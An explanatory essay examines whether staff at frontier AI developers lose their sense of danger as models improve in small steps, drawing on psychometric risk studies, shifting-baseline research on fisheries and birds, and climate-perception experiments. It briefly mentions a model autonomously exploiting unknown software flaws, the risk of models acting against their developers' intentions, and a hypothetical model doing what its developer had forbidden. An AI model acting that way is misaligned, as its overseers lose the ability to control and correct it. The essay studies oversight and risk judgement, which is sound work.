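# How gradual capability growth may erode risk perception inside AI developers

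## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, including how strongly they feel it. In artificial intelligence, the risk perception of people at a handful of companies matters a great deal. These companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They write most of their own safety rules, run most of the tests and decide when a model is ready for use. Their employees with access to models before release ("insiders") judge the danger before almost anyone else can.

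The claim is that insiders' sense of danger fades because capability grows in small steps. Staff get a model slightly stronger than the last, use it every day without anything terrible happening, and soon see it as an ordinary tool. They compare the next model with that tool, rather than with whatever existed when they first thought about the danger, so it too seems a modest step. After enough rounds, a company could be running a system that would have frightened the same people at the start, although nobody there ever considered the total increase in capability and decided to accept it.

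OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described part of this chain. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that after "some initial shock", most people are used to living with AI, and that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He was writing about amazement, though, and people can stop being amazed by AI while still thinking it dangerous.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the argument to whole companies. They argue that each generation of models that developers deploy without catastrophe widens the implicit safety baseline for the next and makes stricter standards harder to defend. They take their title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards. They base their case mostly on accidents in spaceflight,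 nuclear power and aviation, and concede that although the record of AI companies fits their account, "consistency is not proof". Real frogs leave slowly heated water, so the popular image of a frog that stays until it dies is not evidence for the claim either.

### How insiders meet a new model

Most people first encounter a model when it is released, but the developer's staff see it earlier, in stages. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and tests them. Some copies are "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safeguards and so let testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Employees then use the model for their own work while evaluations continue, and after that the developer may release it.

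Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, shows the sequence in one case. Early signs in training suggested a very capable model, so before allowing wide internal use Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small number of partners because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

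The length of this head start varies. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. They think the period has since shortened, citing three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5, though OpenAI's own staff may have had that model for longer.

Safety testing takes up some of the time before a model is released, but an unreleased model is also useful to the company that owns it. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers use models internally for AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, and safety research. A company might prefer not to share such a model with its competitors. Of the 20 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and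 Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

The chain is more plausible for insiders than for the public because insiders see more versions, with smaller differences between them, and spend many more uneventful hours with each. But the chain depends on the steps being small, and sometimes they are not. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, and Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that recent breakthroughs at both companies shocked their own researchers.

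### Four explanations for a calm workforce

A developer's staff might worry less about this year's model than their predecessors worried about a weaker one. One explanation is erosion, in which exposure, rather than new evidence of safety, lowers perceived risk relative to actual risk. Three other processes would also explain the difference, and only one of them is clearly good news.

Researchers may become less worried for a good reason, since people sometimes fear a technology too much and then learn that it is less dangerous than they thought. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than any current chatbot, because it did not know what effects cheap machine-written text would have. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers that worry highly reasonable for its time and the model harmless in hindsight.

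Reduced risk perception is different from higher risk tolerance, in which people see the danger as clearly as before but accept more of it. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, complained that researchers often confuse the two. He defined risk perception as recognising the risk in a situation, and risk tolerance as the amount of risk a person will accept to achieve a goal. That amount can depend on the goal. In a survey Hunter cites, pilots said they would take more risk to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village.

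Hunter then measured risk perception and risk tolerance separately in pilots who visited a government website, about 400 of whom completed every exercise. Pilots who perceived more risk tended to tolerate less of it, but the correlation was mild, so one score was a poor predictor of the other. Perception also had a small correlation with the hazardous events that pilots reported from their own flying, while tolerance had no significant one. The pilots were volunteers judging weather and aircraft, so the sizes of these correlations may differ at AI companies. Researchers could still use the same method there, asking employees how dangerous something is and, separately, how much danger they would accept.

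Competition is the obvious pressure on an AI developer's tolerance for risk. Managers may believe both that a model is dangerous and that a less careful rival will build the same thing if they wait. Individuals can reason similarly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, or making models behave as intended, put the risk of an AI catastrophe within a decade above 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He stayed in his job, perhaps because he accepts the risk or thinks his work reduces it, but this evidence suggests that he still perceives it.

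Finally, selection can lower the average estimate of risk inside a company without changing anyone's mind. If five of ten employees put the chance of a serious accident at 10% and the other five put it at 2%, the average is 6%. If the five more worried employees resign and the company replaces them with people who think like the rest, the average drops to 2%. Some worried staff do leave. The Peak, a newsletter, reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic because he believed that developers had lost control of new models. But many remain. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

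### Erosion in symbols

Let *r* be the actual risk from a company's models and *p* the risk its staff perceive, both measured as the percentage chance of a serious accident in the coming year. The difference *r* − *p* is how much staff underestimate the risk. Erosion means that exposure to the models makes *r* − *p* larger than it would be if the same people had the same information about safety without that exposure.

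On this definition, a fall in *p* alone does not prove erosion. Better safeguards may have lowered *r* by as much, or *p* may have been too high to begin with. Erosion can also happen without a fall in *p*. If each model is more dangerous than the last but staff feel the same as before, *r* − *p* grows while surveys of their feelings show no change.

Let *a* be the company's risk tolerance, meaning the highest risk it will accept, so that it goes ahead whenever *p* is no greater than *a*. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives the value before and after several generations of models.

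| Explanation | Actual risk *r* | Perceived risk *p* (average) | Accepted risk *a* | *r* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 2 → 6 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 4 |
| Justified reassurance | 2 → 2 | 6 → 2 | 3 → 3 | −4 → 0 |
| Higher risk tolerance | 2 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 3 → 7 | 0 → 0 |
| Selection | 6 → 6 | 6 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 4 |

In every row the company ends by going ahead, and an outside observer would see only that. Erosion and selection end with the same gap. Under justified reassurance, *r* − *p* also rises by four points, because staff started out overestimating the danger. The definition therefore depends mainly on the word "exposure", because someone who could measure *r* and *p* perfectly would still have to show what changed them.

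### Evidence that would separate them

Nobody can measure *r* for a catastrophe that has never happened, so useful evidence has to come from comparisons that do not require knowing *r*.

Repeated surveys of the same people are the natural place to begin, because they remove most of the selection effects that make a single survey hard to interpret. If a single survey showed that the heaviest users of a new model were also the calmest, use might have calmed them, or calm people might have chosen to use it more. This problem is well known in health research. *Who Takes Precautionary Action in the Face of the New H1N1 Influenza?* points out that one-off surveys mix two opposite effects: people who feel at risk take precautions, and people who take none feel, correctly, more at risk.

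A Norwegian study suggests that it is risky to infer what staff perceive from what their company does, instead of surveying them. *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures* (Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik, 2026) used four survey rounds from 2020 on COVID-19. People's perceived risk in one round did not predict how well they followed the rules in the next, and their compliance did not predict their later perceived risk. If that holds inside AI companies, staff may be frightened at a reckless firm or calm at a careful one.

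An existing panel on AI could serve as a model for measuring erosion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) rated, on a ten-point scale, how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They had answered the same question about nine months earlier, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This doesn't measure perceived danger, because a large impact can be good. The panel's next round, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), included a question about danger. The median expert gave a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. With those answers as a baseline, researchers could test for erosion by asking insiders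 the same question before they start using a new model and again after some months with it.

Such a survey would have to follow people who quit, or selection would again bias the results. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, researchers asked residents three times about the health effects of radiation, and *Changes in Risk Perception of the Health Effects of Radiation* cautions that those who answered every time may have trusted the authorities more than those who did not.

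Even a perfect panel of insiders would not be enough to distinguish erosion from justified reassurance, since both can lower *p* in the same person. Comparing insiders with informed outsiders helps. Let *q* be the risk that outsiders perceive from the same models, and let Δ be the change in a quantity over some period. The gap changes by Δ*r* − Δ*p* for insiders and by Δ*r* − Δ*q* for outsiders. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the unknown Δ*r* and leaves Δ*q* − Δ*p*. If both groups have the same information and perceived risk falls further, or rises less, among insiders, exposure is the likely reason.

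The condition about information is hard to meet. Insiders may know of safeguards that would reassure anybody. They may also know of alarming test results, which would raise *p* and hide any erosion. Outsiders have some exposure too, because they use the public models every day. The best comparison group would be people who have been fully briefed by the developer but have not spent months working with the model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) made a rougher comparison and found no systematic differences between industry professionals and other experts in the panel's first three rounds. But "industry" includes many people who have never used an unreleased frontier model.

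Responses to warning signs are more direct evidence of how a developer perceives risk. Suppose a model does something its developer had forbidden, and the team stops work to investigate. Two generations later, the team only logs a similar event. If the team can name what it learned in between, that is reassurance. If its members still rate the event as dangerous but carry on, their tolerance has risen. If they rate it as less dangerous without a new finding to support that, their risk perception has eroded. In the one example above, Anthropic became more cautious. It added a review for Mythos Preview that it had not required before, and it judged the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions to be very low "but higher than for previous models". But this is the company's own account, and it concerns an unusually large jump in capability, where the chain would predict the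 least dulling of risk perception.

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when they appear, and revise it from time to time. Barkett and colleagues propose matching each revision to the events before it, which would suggest learning if the revision follows new safety information and normalization if it follows a competitive event. They would add the testimony of departed researchers to the same timeline, since several describe standards slipping as one deployment after another passed without visible harm. However, people who resigned in protest are a selected group. Timing also can't show whether a company that loosens its rules the month after a rival's launch has lost its sense of the danger or still sees it but has decided that it can't delay. Only the reasons that people inside the company wrote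 down at the time could settle that.

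## Familiarity and perceived risk in psychometric studies

Exposure could lower insiders' risk perception most directly through familiarity, because a hazard that people live with every day may feel smaller than a new one. The usual evidence comes from psychometric studies, in which people rate many hazards and researchers identify which features go with high perceived risk. These studies strongly support the claim that people see more risk in hazards they dread, but they offer only weak support for the claim that familiar hazards seem less risky, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

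### How the method works

The method dates from 1978, when the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013. They kept the list and almost all of the wording.

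In the first task, some participants judged only risks and others only benefits. The 33 people in the 2013 risk group considered the chance of dying from each item and ranked all 30. They then gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others against it, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who answered "too high" also said how many times safer the item should be. Dividing the average risk score by the average answer gives an acceptable level of risk. Motor vehicles, for example, scored 50, and the risk group wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.

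Finally, the participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as how new the risk is, how much control people have over it and how much they dread it. Many of these scales overlap. For instance, risks rated as old also tend to be rated as well understood. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that uses such overlaps to replace many scales with a few dimensions, or factors.

The researchers average the ratings across people, which leaves nine numbers for each hazard. They compute the correlation between every pair of scales across the 30 hazards, then find the weighted sum of the scales that captures the most variation between hazards. This sum is the first factor. The second factor is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first. Each scale's correlation with a factor is its "loading" on that factor. The mean of the nine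 squared loadings is the share of the variation that the factor captures.

In the 2013 data, the first factor captured 47% of the variation and the second 37%. Researchers usually call them the unknown factor and the dread factor, because of the scales that load on them most heavily:

| Scale | A high score means | Unknown factor | Dread factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge among people exposed | They do not know the risk | 0.98 | 0.03 |
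| Newness | The risk is old | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Scientific knowledge | Science does not know the risk | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Immediacy | The harm comes later | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Severity | An accident is certain to kill | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Voluntariness | People do not choose the risk | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Control | Skill or care can avoid harm | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Catastrophic potential | Many people die at once | −0.18 | 0.85 |
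| Dread | People have a gut-level dread of it | −0.20 | 0.90 |

Similar factors appear with other lists and other people. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, made the method widely known with a map of 81 hazards. On that map, DNA technology and radioactive waste were high on both factors, and bicycles and power mowers were low on both. Microwave ovens seemed unknown but not dreadful, while nerve gas seemed dreadful but well understood. Some studies also find a third factor, the number of people exposed, as Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) note in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

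The percentages above describe how hazards differ on the nine scales, not how risky people think the hazards are. In the 1978 study, the unknown factor explained 59% of the variation in the scales and the dread factor only 21%, but the scales that correlated with perceived risk were dread and severity.

### Dread matters more than newness

A common summary of this research is that people see more risk in a hazard the more they dread it and the less familiar it is. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, published correlations that allow a direct test. They took ratings of the same 30 hazards by 95 lay people (members of the League, members of a business club, and students) and calculated how strongly each scale went with perceived risk. They did this first across hazards, using average ratings, and then across people who were judging the same hazard:

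| Characteristic | Across 30 hazards | Across people, average of all hazards | Across people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Known to people exposed | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Familiarity | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The first column supports only half of the summary. Squaring the correlations shows that dread alone accounts for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, and familiarity for about 0.25%. Hazards that seemed well known to the people exposed to them even scored slightly higher for risk, although with 30 hazards a correlation of 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

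In the 2013 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber found, more surprisingly, that people judged a risk to be higher the better they thought it was understood, other things equal. When the two factors were used to predict perceived risk, a one-unit rise on the dread factor added 4.4 points, while a one-unit rise on the unknown factor subtracted 4.5. This makes sense for smoking, handguns and police work, which all ranked near the top for risk and have well-known dangers.

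With all nine scales as predictors, two things people might call familiarity had opposite effects on perceived risk. Perceived risk rose by 14.4 points for each one-point move towards "new", but by 17.3 for each one-point move towards "known precisely" by those exposed. By these estimates, people would rate a technology 2.9 points riskier if it became one point older and one point better known. The exact numbers are unreliable because old hazards were nearly always the well-known ones (the two scales had a correlation of −0.86), and 30 hazards are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping scales reliably.

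The distinction between novelty and knowledge is still useful for thinking about AI developers. After six months with a model, an employee may find it less novel but also know much more about how it fails. The lost novelty might calm them while the knowledge alarms them, so familiarity alone doesn't predict whether they will see the model as more or less risky.

If familiarity works mainly by making a hazard seem less unknown, it should leave most of the perceived risk in place. Nuclear power fits this prediction. In 1978 it stood out from almost everything else on both the dread and unknown factors. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth out of 30 on the unknown factor, but it still had the highest dread rating of any item and ranked second in perceived risk, behind handguns. Decades of living with reactors seem to have made them less mysterious to Americans but not much less frightening.

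However, the wording of the dread scale blurs the line between the two factors. Its low end describes risks that people have come to accept as part of life and can think about calmly. Someone who got used to a hazard would therefore give it a lower dread rating, even if they had learned nothing about it, so researchers can't assume that familiarity affects only the weaker factor.

*Judging dread* (Griffiths, 2015) examines whether people who report dread are reporting a feeling or a judgement about how bad the consequences would be. In the 2013 data, dread and severity had a correlation of 0.75, so the two can't be distinguished from the ratings alone. The distinction matters because months of uneventful work could weaken a feeling but should have little effect on a judgement of severity, since an ordinary working day contains no information about how many people the worst accident would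 kill.

### Familiarity and the meaning of accidents

The unknown factor matters more when people decide how seriously to take an accident. Slovic and colleagues first asked 21 women about ten imaginary accidents. Some had high death tolls but familiar causes, such as a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people. Others killed few people but suggested that something was wrong with a whole technology, such as a partial reactor meltdown that kills one. The number of deaths determined how much grief the women expected an accident to cause. How worried they would be and how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat depended on how much the accident revealed about the hazard, not on the number of deaths.

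The same researchers then asked 78 students to imagine, for each of 30 activities, an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how far it would warn society that similar or worse accidents were likely. These ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the dread factor and 0.71 with the unknown factor. Because the two factors have little or no correlation with each other, squaring these figures gives their separate shares of the differences in warning value, about 34% for dread and about 50% for the unknown factor.

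An AI developer's staff could therefore keep the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe and still become slower to react. They might stop work to investigate odd behaviour in an unfamiliar model, but dismiss the same behaviour as an ordinary fault in a model they thought they understood. This extrapolates from students comparing different technologies, but it suggests that researchers should ask insiders how they would interpret a particular incident, as well as how dangerous they think AI is.

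### From comparing hazards to following a person

Most of the results so far come from comparing different hazards. The claim about insiders concerns how one person's perception of one technology's risk changes over time. A pattern across hazards can hide such a change or suggest one that didn't happen.

Let *p* again be perceived risk, this time on an arbitrary rating scale. Suppose it rises with the severity of a hazard's accidents, *s*, and falls with the hazard's familiarity, *f*, so that *p* = β*s* − γ*f*. If *s* and *f* each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the covariance between perceived risk and familiarity across hazards is βρ − γ. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, older hazards tended to be deadlier, with a correlation of 0.39 that was not statistically significant. If we use that correlation as ρ and invent values of 0.7 for β and 0.27 for γ, the covariance is 0.7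 × 0.39 − 0.27, or almost exactly zero. A researcher would then find no link between familiarity and perceived risk, even though every person in the study became calmer as a hazard grew more familiar.

The opposite mistake is possible too. If societies ban the most dangerous products soon after they appear, the products that last long enough to become familiar will be the safer ones. Familiar products would then get low risk scores even if nobody changed their mind about any of them.

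Comparing people who judge the same hazard is closer to the claim, but the psychometric model does much worse at this. In Slovic and colleagues' data, the average correlation with perceived risk fell from 0.68 to 0.19 for dread and was −0.09 for familiarity. Dread accounts for less than 4% of the variance in perceived risk between people, and familiarity for less than 1%. So a model that predicts a group's average ratings well may explain little about why one member is more worried than another.

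Slovic and colleagues give two reasons why such numbers may understate the relationships. Careless answers weaken correlations between individuals but mostly cancel out in averages. And if everyone gives a hazard the same dread rating, dread can't correlate with anything else for that hazard. They point to a 1982 study of nuclear power by Gerald Gardner and colleagues, who looked for people who would disagree. Their 367 respondents included environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the patterns found when comparing hazards reappeared.

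The second reason matters to anyone who plans to survey a single AI developer. If all its staff had become equally used to their models, familiarity would not correlate with perceived risk among them, even if it had lowered the risk that each of them perceived.

Some studies of individuals find a clearer effect. Kwon, Yoo and Song (2020), in *Korean Consumers' Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information*, surveyed 600 adults in South Korea, where toxic humidifier disinfectants had killed many people. Those who found household chemicals more familiar saw less risk in them, while those who felt more fear or saw more potential for catastrophe saw more risk. Their model explained about 59% of the differences in perceived risk between people. That figure may be too high, because some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, which makes unrelated answers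 look connected. But this habit is unlikely to explain why familiarity went with lower perceived risk, because such people would have agreed that the products were both familiar and risky.

This survey also questioned the same people twice, first after they read about the products' hazards and again after they read how to use the products safely. Perceived risk, fear and the sense of control all rose, while familiarity stayed the same. No comparison group answered twice without the safety instructions, so thinking about the subject for longer may have contributed to the increases. Still, learning how to handle a danger did not reassure these people, and staff at AI developers receive a lot of that kind of information.

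### Workers who live with a hazard

Workers in dangerous jobs are more like insiders at AI developers than consumers are, because they are exposed to risk as part of their daily work. Kwon and colleagues report mixed findings from earlier research on such workers. Disaster rescue staff saw less risk in the kinds of disaster they knew better, and nurses who knew more about influenza saw less risk in it. But nuclear power plant employees who knew more about radiation saw more risk.

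Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues (2022), in *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, applied the psychometric method to 345 workers at two phosphate mines in Jordan and Egypt. The dread and unknown factors appeared again, and immediacy, catastrophic potential and dread best predicted perceived risk. Of eight hazards, the miners rated occupational disease both the most unknown and the riskiest, which fits the common summary that unfamiliar hazards seem riskier. Noise and vibration do not fit it, since they were among the least familiar hazards but got the lowest risk rating.

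The miners answered the questionnaire only once, and 87% of respondents had less than five years' experience. The survey can't show whether they had been more worried when they started, or how worried they would be after twenty years underground.

Comparing the original psychometric study with its replication 35 years later gives a rough view of change over time. On average, the 30 hazards moved 0.9 points towards "old" on the seven-point newness scale, and 0.8 points towards their risks being "known precisely" by those exposed. If familiarity reduces dread, dread should have fallen, but its average barely changed, from 2.85 in 1978 to 2.84 in 2013.

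People had become more accepting, however. In 1978, participants judged that a risk should be lower in 50% of cases and that it was acceptable in 40%. In 2013, those figures were 26% and 66%. The 2013 group gave handguns the highest risk score on the list, yet on average wanted them hardly any safer. This looks more like a rise in risk tolerance than a fall in risk perception. The evidence is weak, because the two groups contained different people and many of the risks had actually fallen. For example, the share of Americans who smoked dropped from 34% to 19%.

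### Experts and lay people

Insiders are experts on AI, and experts in the early studies judged risk differently from lay people. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared people's risk scores with the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, against 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of lay people. The experts' judgements were not related to any of the nine scales, including dread and newness. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

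Lay people's estimates of annual fatalities were fairly close to the technical estimates, but they also counted other things as part of risk, especially the potential for disaster. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one.

If AI researchers think like these experts, neither dread nor familiarity should influence them much. But the experts could rely on death statistics for most of the list, and no such statistics exist for an AI catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues list as an open question whether experts who must go beyond hard evidence run into the same difficulties as lay people. Clahsen and colleagues suggest that technical risk assessment is a type of risk perception that experts have made as systematic and objective as they can, and there is less data to make it objective for catastrophic AI risks. The experts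 in *Rating the Risks* also judged a broad list of other people's technologies, whereas AI developers' staff judge the one they build.

### Liking the technology

People also judge risk by how they feel about a thing, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who likes a technology tends to see its benefits as large and its risks as small, so learning about a new benefit can lower their estimate of the risk even if the benefit has nothing to do with safety. Familiarity can contribute to this. Humair, Kueffer and Siegrist (2014) note in *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?* that repeated exposure to something can be enough to make people view it more favourably.

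In the psychometric studies, average perceived risk and average perceived benefit were unrelated across the 30 hazards in both 1978 and 2013. But averages can hide differences between people. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Tiemann and Tiemann that grouped people by how they related risk to benefit. "Polarised" people saw beneficial activities as safe and useless ones as dangerous, as the affect heuristic would predict. "Trade-off" people saw some activities as both very risky and very beneficial. An AI researcher who expects both cures for diseases and a serious chance of catastrophe thinks like the second group, so enthusiasm for AI is not by itself a sign that someone underestimates its risks.

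Staff at AI developers have unusually strong reasons to like what they build. It pays their salaries, helps with their work, and fascinates many of them. A survey of Swiss horticulturists by Humair and colleagues comes closer to that situation than most risk research, because the people who sell garden plants have both expertise and a financial interest. Garden plants from abroad sometimes spread into the wild and damage ecosystems. The researchers asked 625 horticulturists, mostly general managers, about 18 ornamental plants, of which Swiss authorities considered four harmful and eight potentially harmful.

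The horticulturists saw less environmental risk in more familiar plants and more in plants they believed were foreign, though they were often wrong about which ones were. Those who perceived more risk were more willing to do something about it, but those who saw more benefit in selling foreign plants were less willing. On average, they were still concerned enough to favour rules against known invasive species, and could well imagine removing officially blacklisted plants from their stock. Many also worried about competitors. On a six-point scale of agreement, they gave an average of 3.66 to the statement that customers might buy a risky plant elsewhere if they refused to sell it.

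The survey can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of profit, because it measured a plant's familiarity by its importance to horticulture. A plant that a nursery sells every week is both well known to its staff and good for business. The same problem would arise at an AI developer, where the models that employees use most are often the ones that earn the most money. A study could separate the two by comparing employees who own shares with contractors who own none but have worked with the same models for just as long.

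## Shifting baselines: judging each model against the last one

In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly suggested that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as normal. Each scientist could therefore correctly measure the decline during their own career while the profession underestimated the total.

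Something similar could happen at an AI developer whose staff judge each model against the last one. They would only have to forget, or never learn, how much weaker models used to be. This differs from familiarity, where people grow calmer about a model they already know.

### Fishers who never saw the large fish

About ten years after Pauly's essay, researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although this was within living memory.

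Longer careers explain part of the difference. Someone who has fished for fifty years has had more chances of a record catch than someone who has fished for five, even if the sea never changed. But that wouldn't explain why younger fishers were unaware of the earlier abundance. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, a study by other researchers, found a similar gap in the north of the same gulf, where older fishers tended to perceive a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

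*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a case from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Among older fishermen who hauled nets in from the beach, 73% recognised that people had overfished a certain shark. Beginners knew the shark was scarce but wrongly thought it was naturally rare there. Meanwhile, fish that earlier crews had ignored or used only as bait had become the main catch.

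A recent hire at an AI developer could make the same kind of mistake. They might know exactly what the current model can do, but assume that models have been able to do most of it for years.

### Newcomers who never knew and veterans who forget

Pauly's syndrome can arise in two ways, which Sarah Papworth and colleagues separated in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). In generational amnesia, newcomers never saw the past and nobody tells them about it. In personal amnesia, people who saw the past forget it and come to believe that things were always as they are now. The researchers asked people in an English village about the local birds and found signs of both.

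When older and younger people describe the past differently, the cause may be generational amnesia. An older person may have personal amnesia if they describe the past as being like the present and records show otherwise. Both tests need records that do not depend on memory. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) quotes one of the researchers as warning that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring as a baseline. The same argument supports using fixed reference points in AI.

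A larger study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used online questionnaires about ten British bird species and again found generational amnesia. Personal amnesia was much rarer. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), a few participants had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change. Older participants were more likely to know how far the house sparrow and the tree pipit had declined, and to support protecting them. Age could affect support for conservation in other ways, but the result fits the worry that people who don't know about a loss will do less about it.

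The evidence is weaker for professionals. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* tested environmental managers and found that experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought six species were, had been at their peak, or should be. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample revealed would probably be too small to matter in practice. The managers' views on which species deserved priority showed a hint of generational amnesia for only one of the six.

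Staff at AI developers are probably more like these managers than like fishers. They have test results for every earlier model and can often run the old models again, whereas fishers cannot go back and count the grouper of 1950.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

People can adjust their idea of normal within a few years, much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured this with 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year.

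Some counties had warmed since the 1980s, some had cooled, and the change varied with the season, so the researchers could compare places where a given temperature was unusual with places where it had become common. They also controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

In cold weather, a week 3°C colder than the old average drew extra comment at first, but not after more than five years of such cold. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, although those estimates were less precise. Moore and colleagues inferred from the timing that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that years two to four count most.

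They then applied this moving baseline to climate simulations that run to 2100 and assume high emissions. Temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average but stayed only slightly above what people would have come to expect by then. On average, 26% of years were colder than expected.

To check whether people had stopped commenting because they had learned to cope, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme cold and humid heat still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. If staff at AI developers behave similarly, many may still be uneasy about danger after they stop talking about it. A researcher who counted worried messages on a company's internal chat could then wrongly conclude that staff perceived less risk.

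The weather study suggests that a moving baseline can affect what people believe as well as what they talk about. In a preliminary analysis, belief in climate change was related to how far local temperatures departed from the recent baseline, even after the researchers accounted for total warming. They also caution that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires than to changes in average temperature. A serious AI accident would probably resemble a flood in this respect, while a small improvement in a model's programming ability is more like a slight rise in average temperature.

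### Gradual change on a graph

People can also underrate a gradual change when they can see the whole record. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told more than 700 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of lake skating. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw only whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains that the researchers generated the two sets of data with matching correlations so that neither trend was stronger.

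SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports that people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. With data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. The lake groups even perceived a larger rise in temperature, although they had seen no temperatures.

A further experiment with about 400 people suggested why. Of those who saw the lake data, 73% said there was a point at which the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who perceived such a point rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual.

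Neither kind of amnesia can explain these results, because both groups saw all 80 years at once. The steady curve made less of an impression. However, the experiments do not show that the temperature group underestimated the effect of climate change, because there is no correct answer to how badly it affected an imaginary town. The loss of skating may also have upset people more than a rise of a few degrees.

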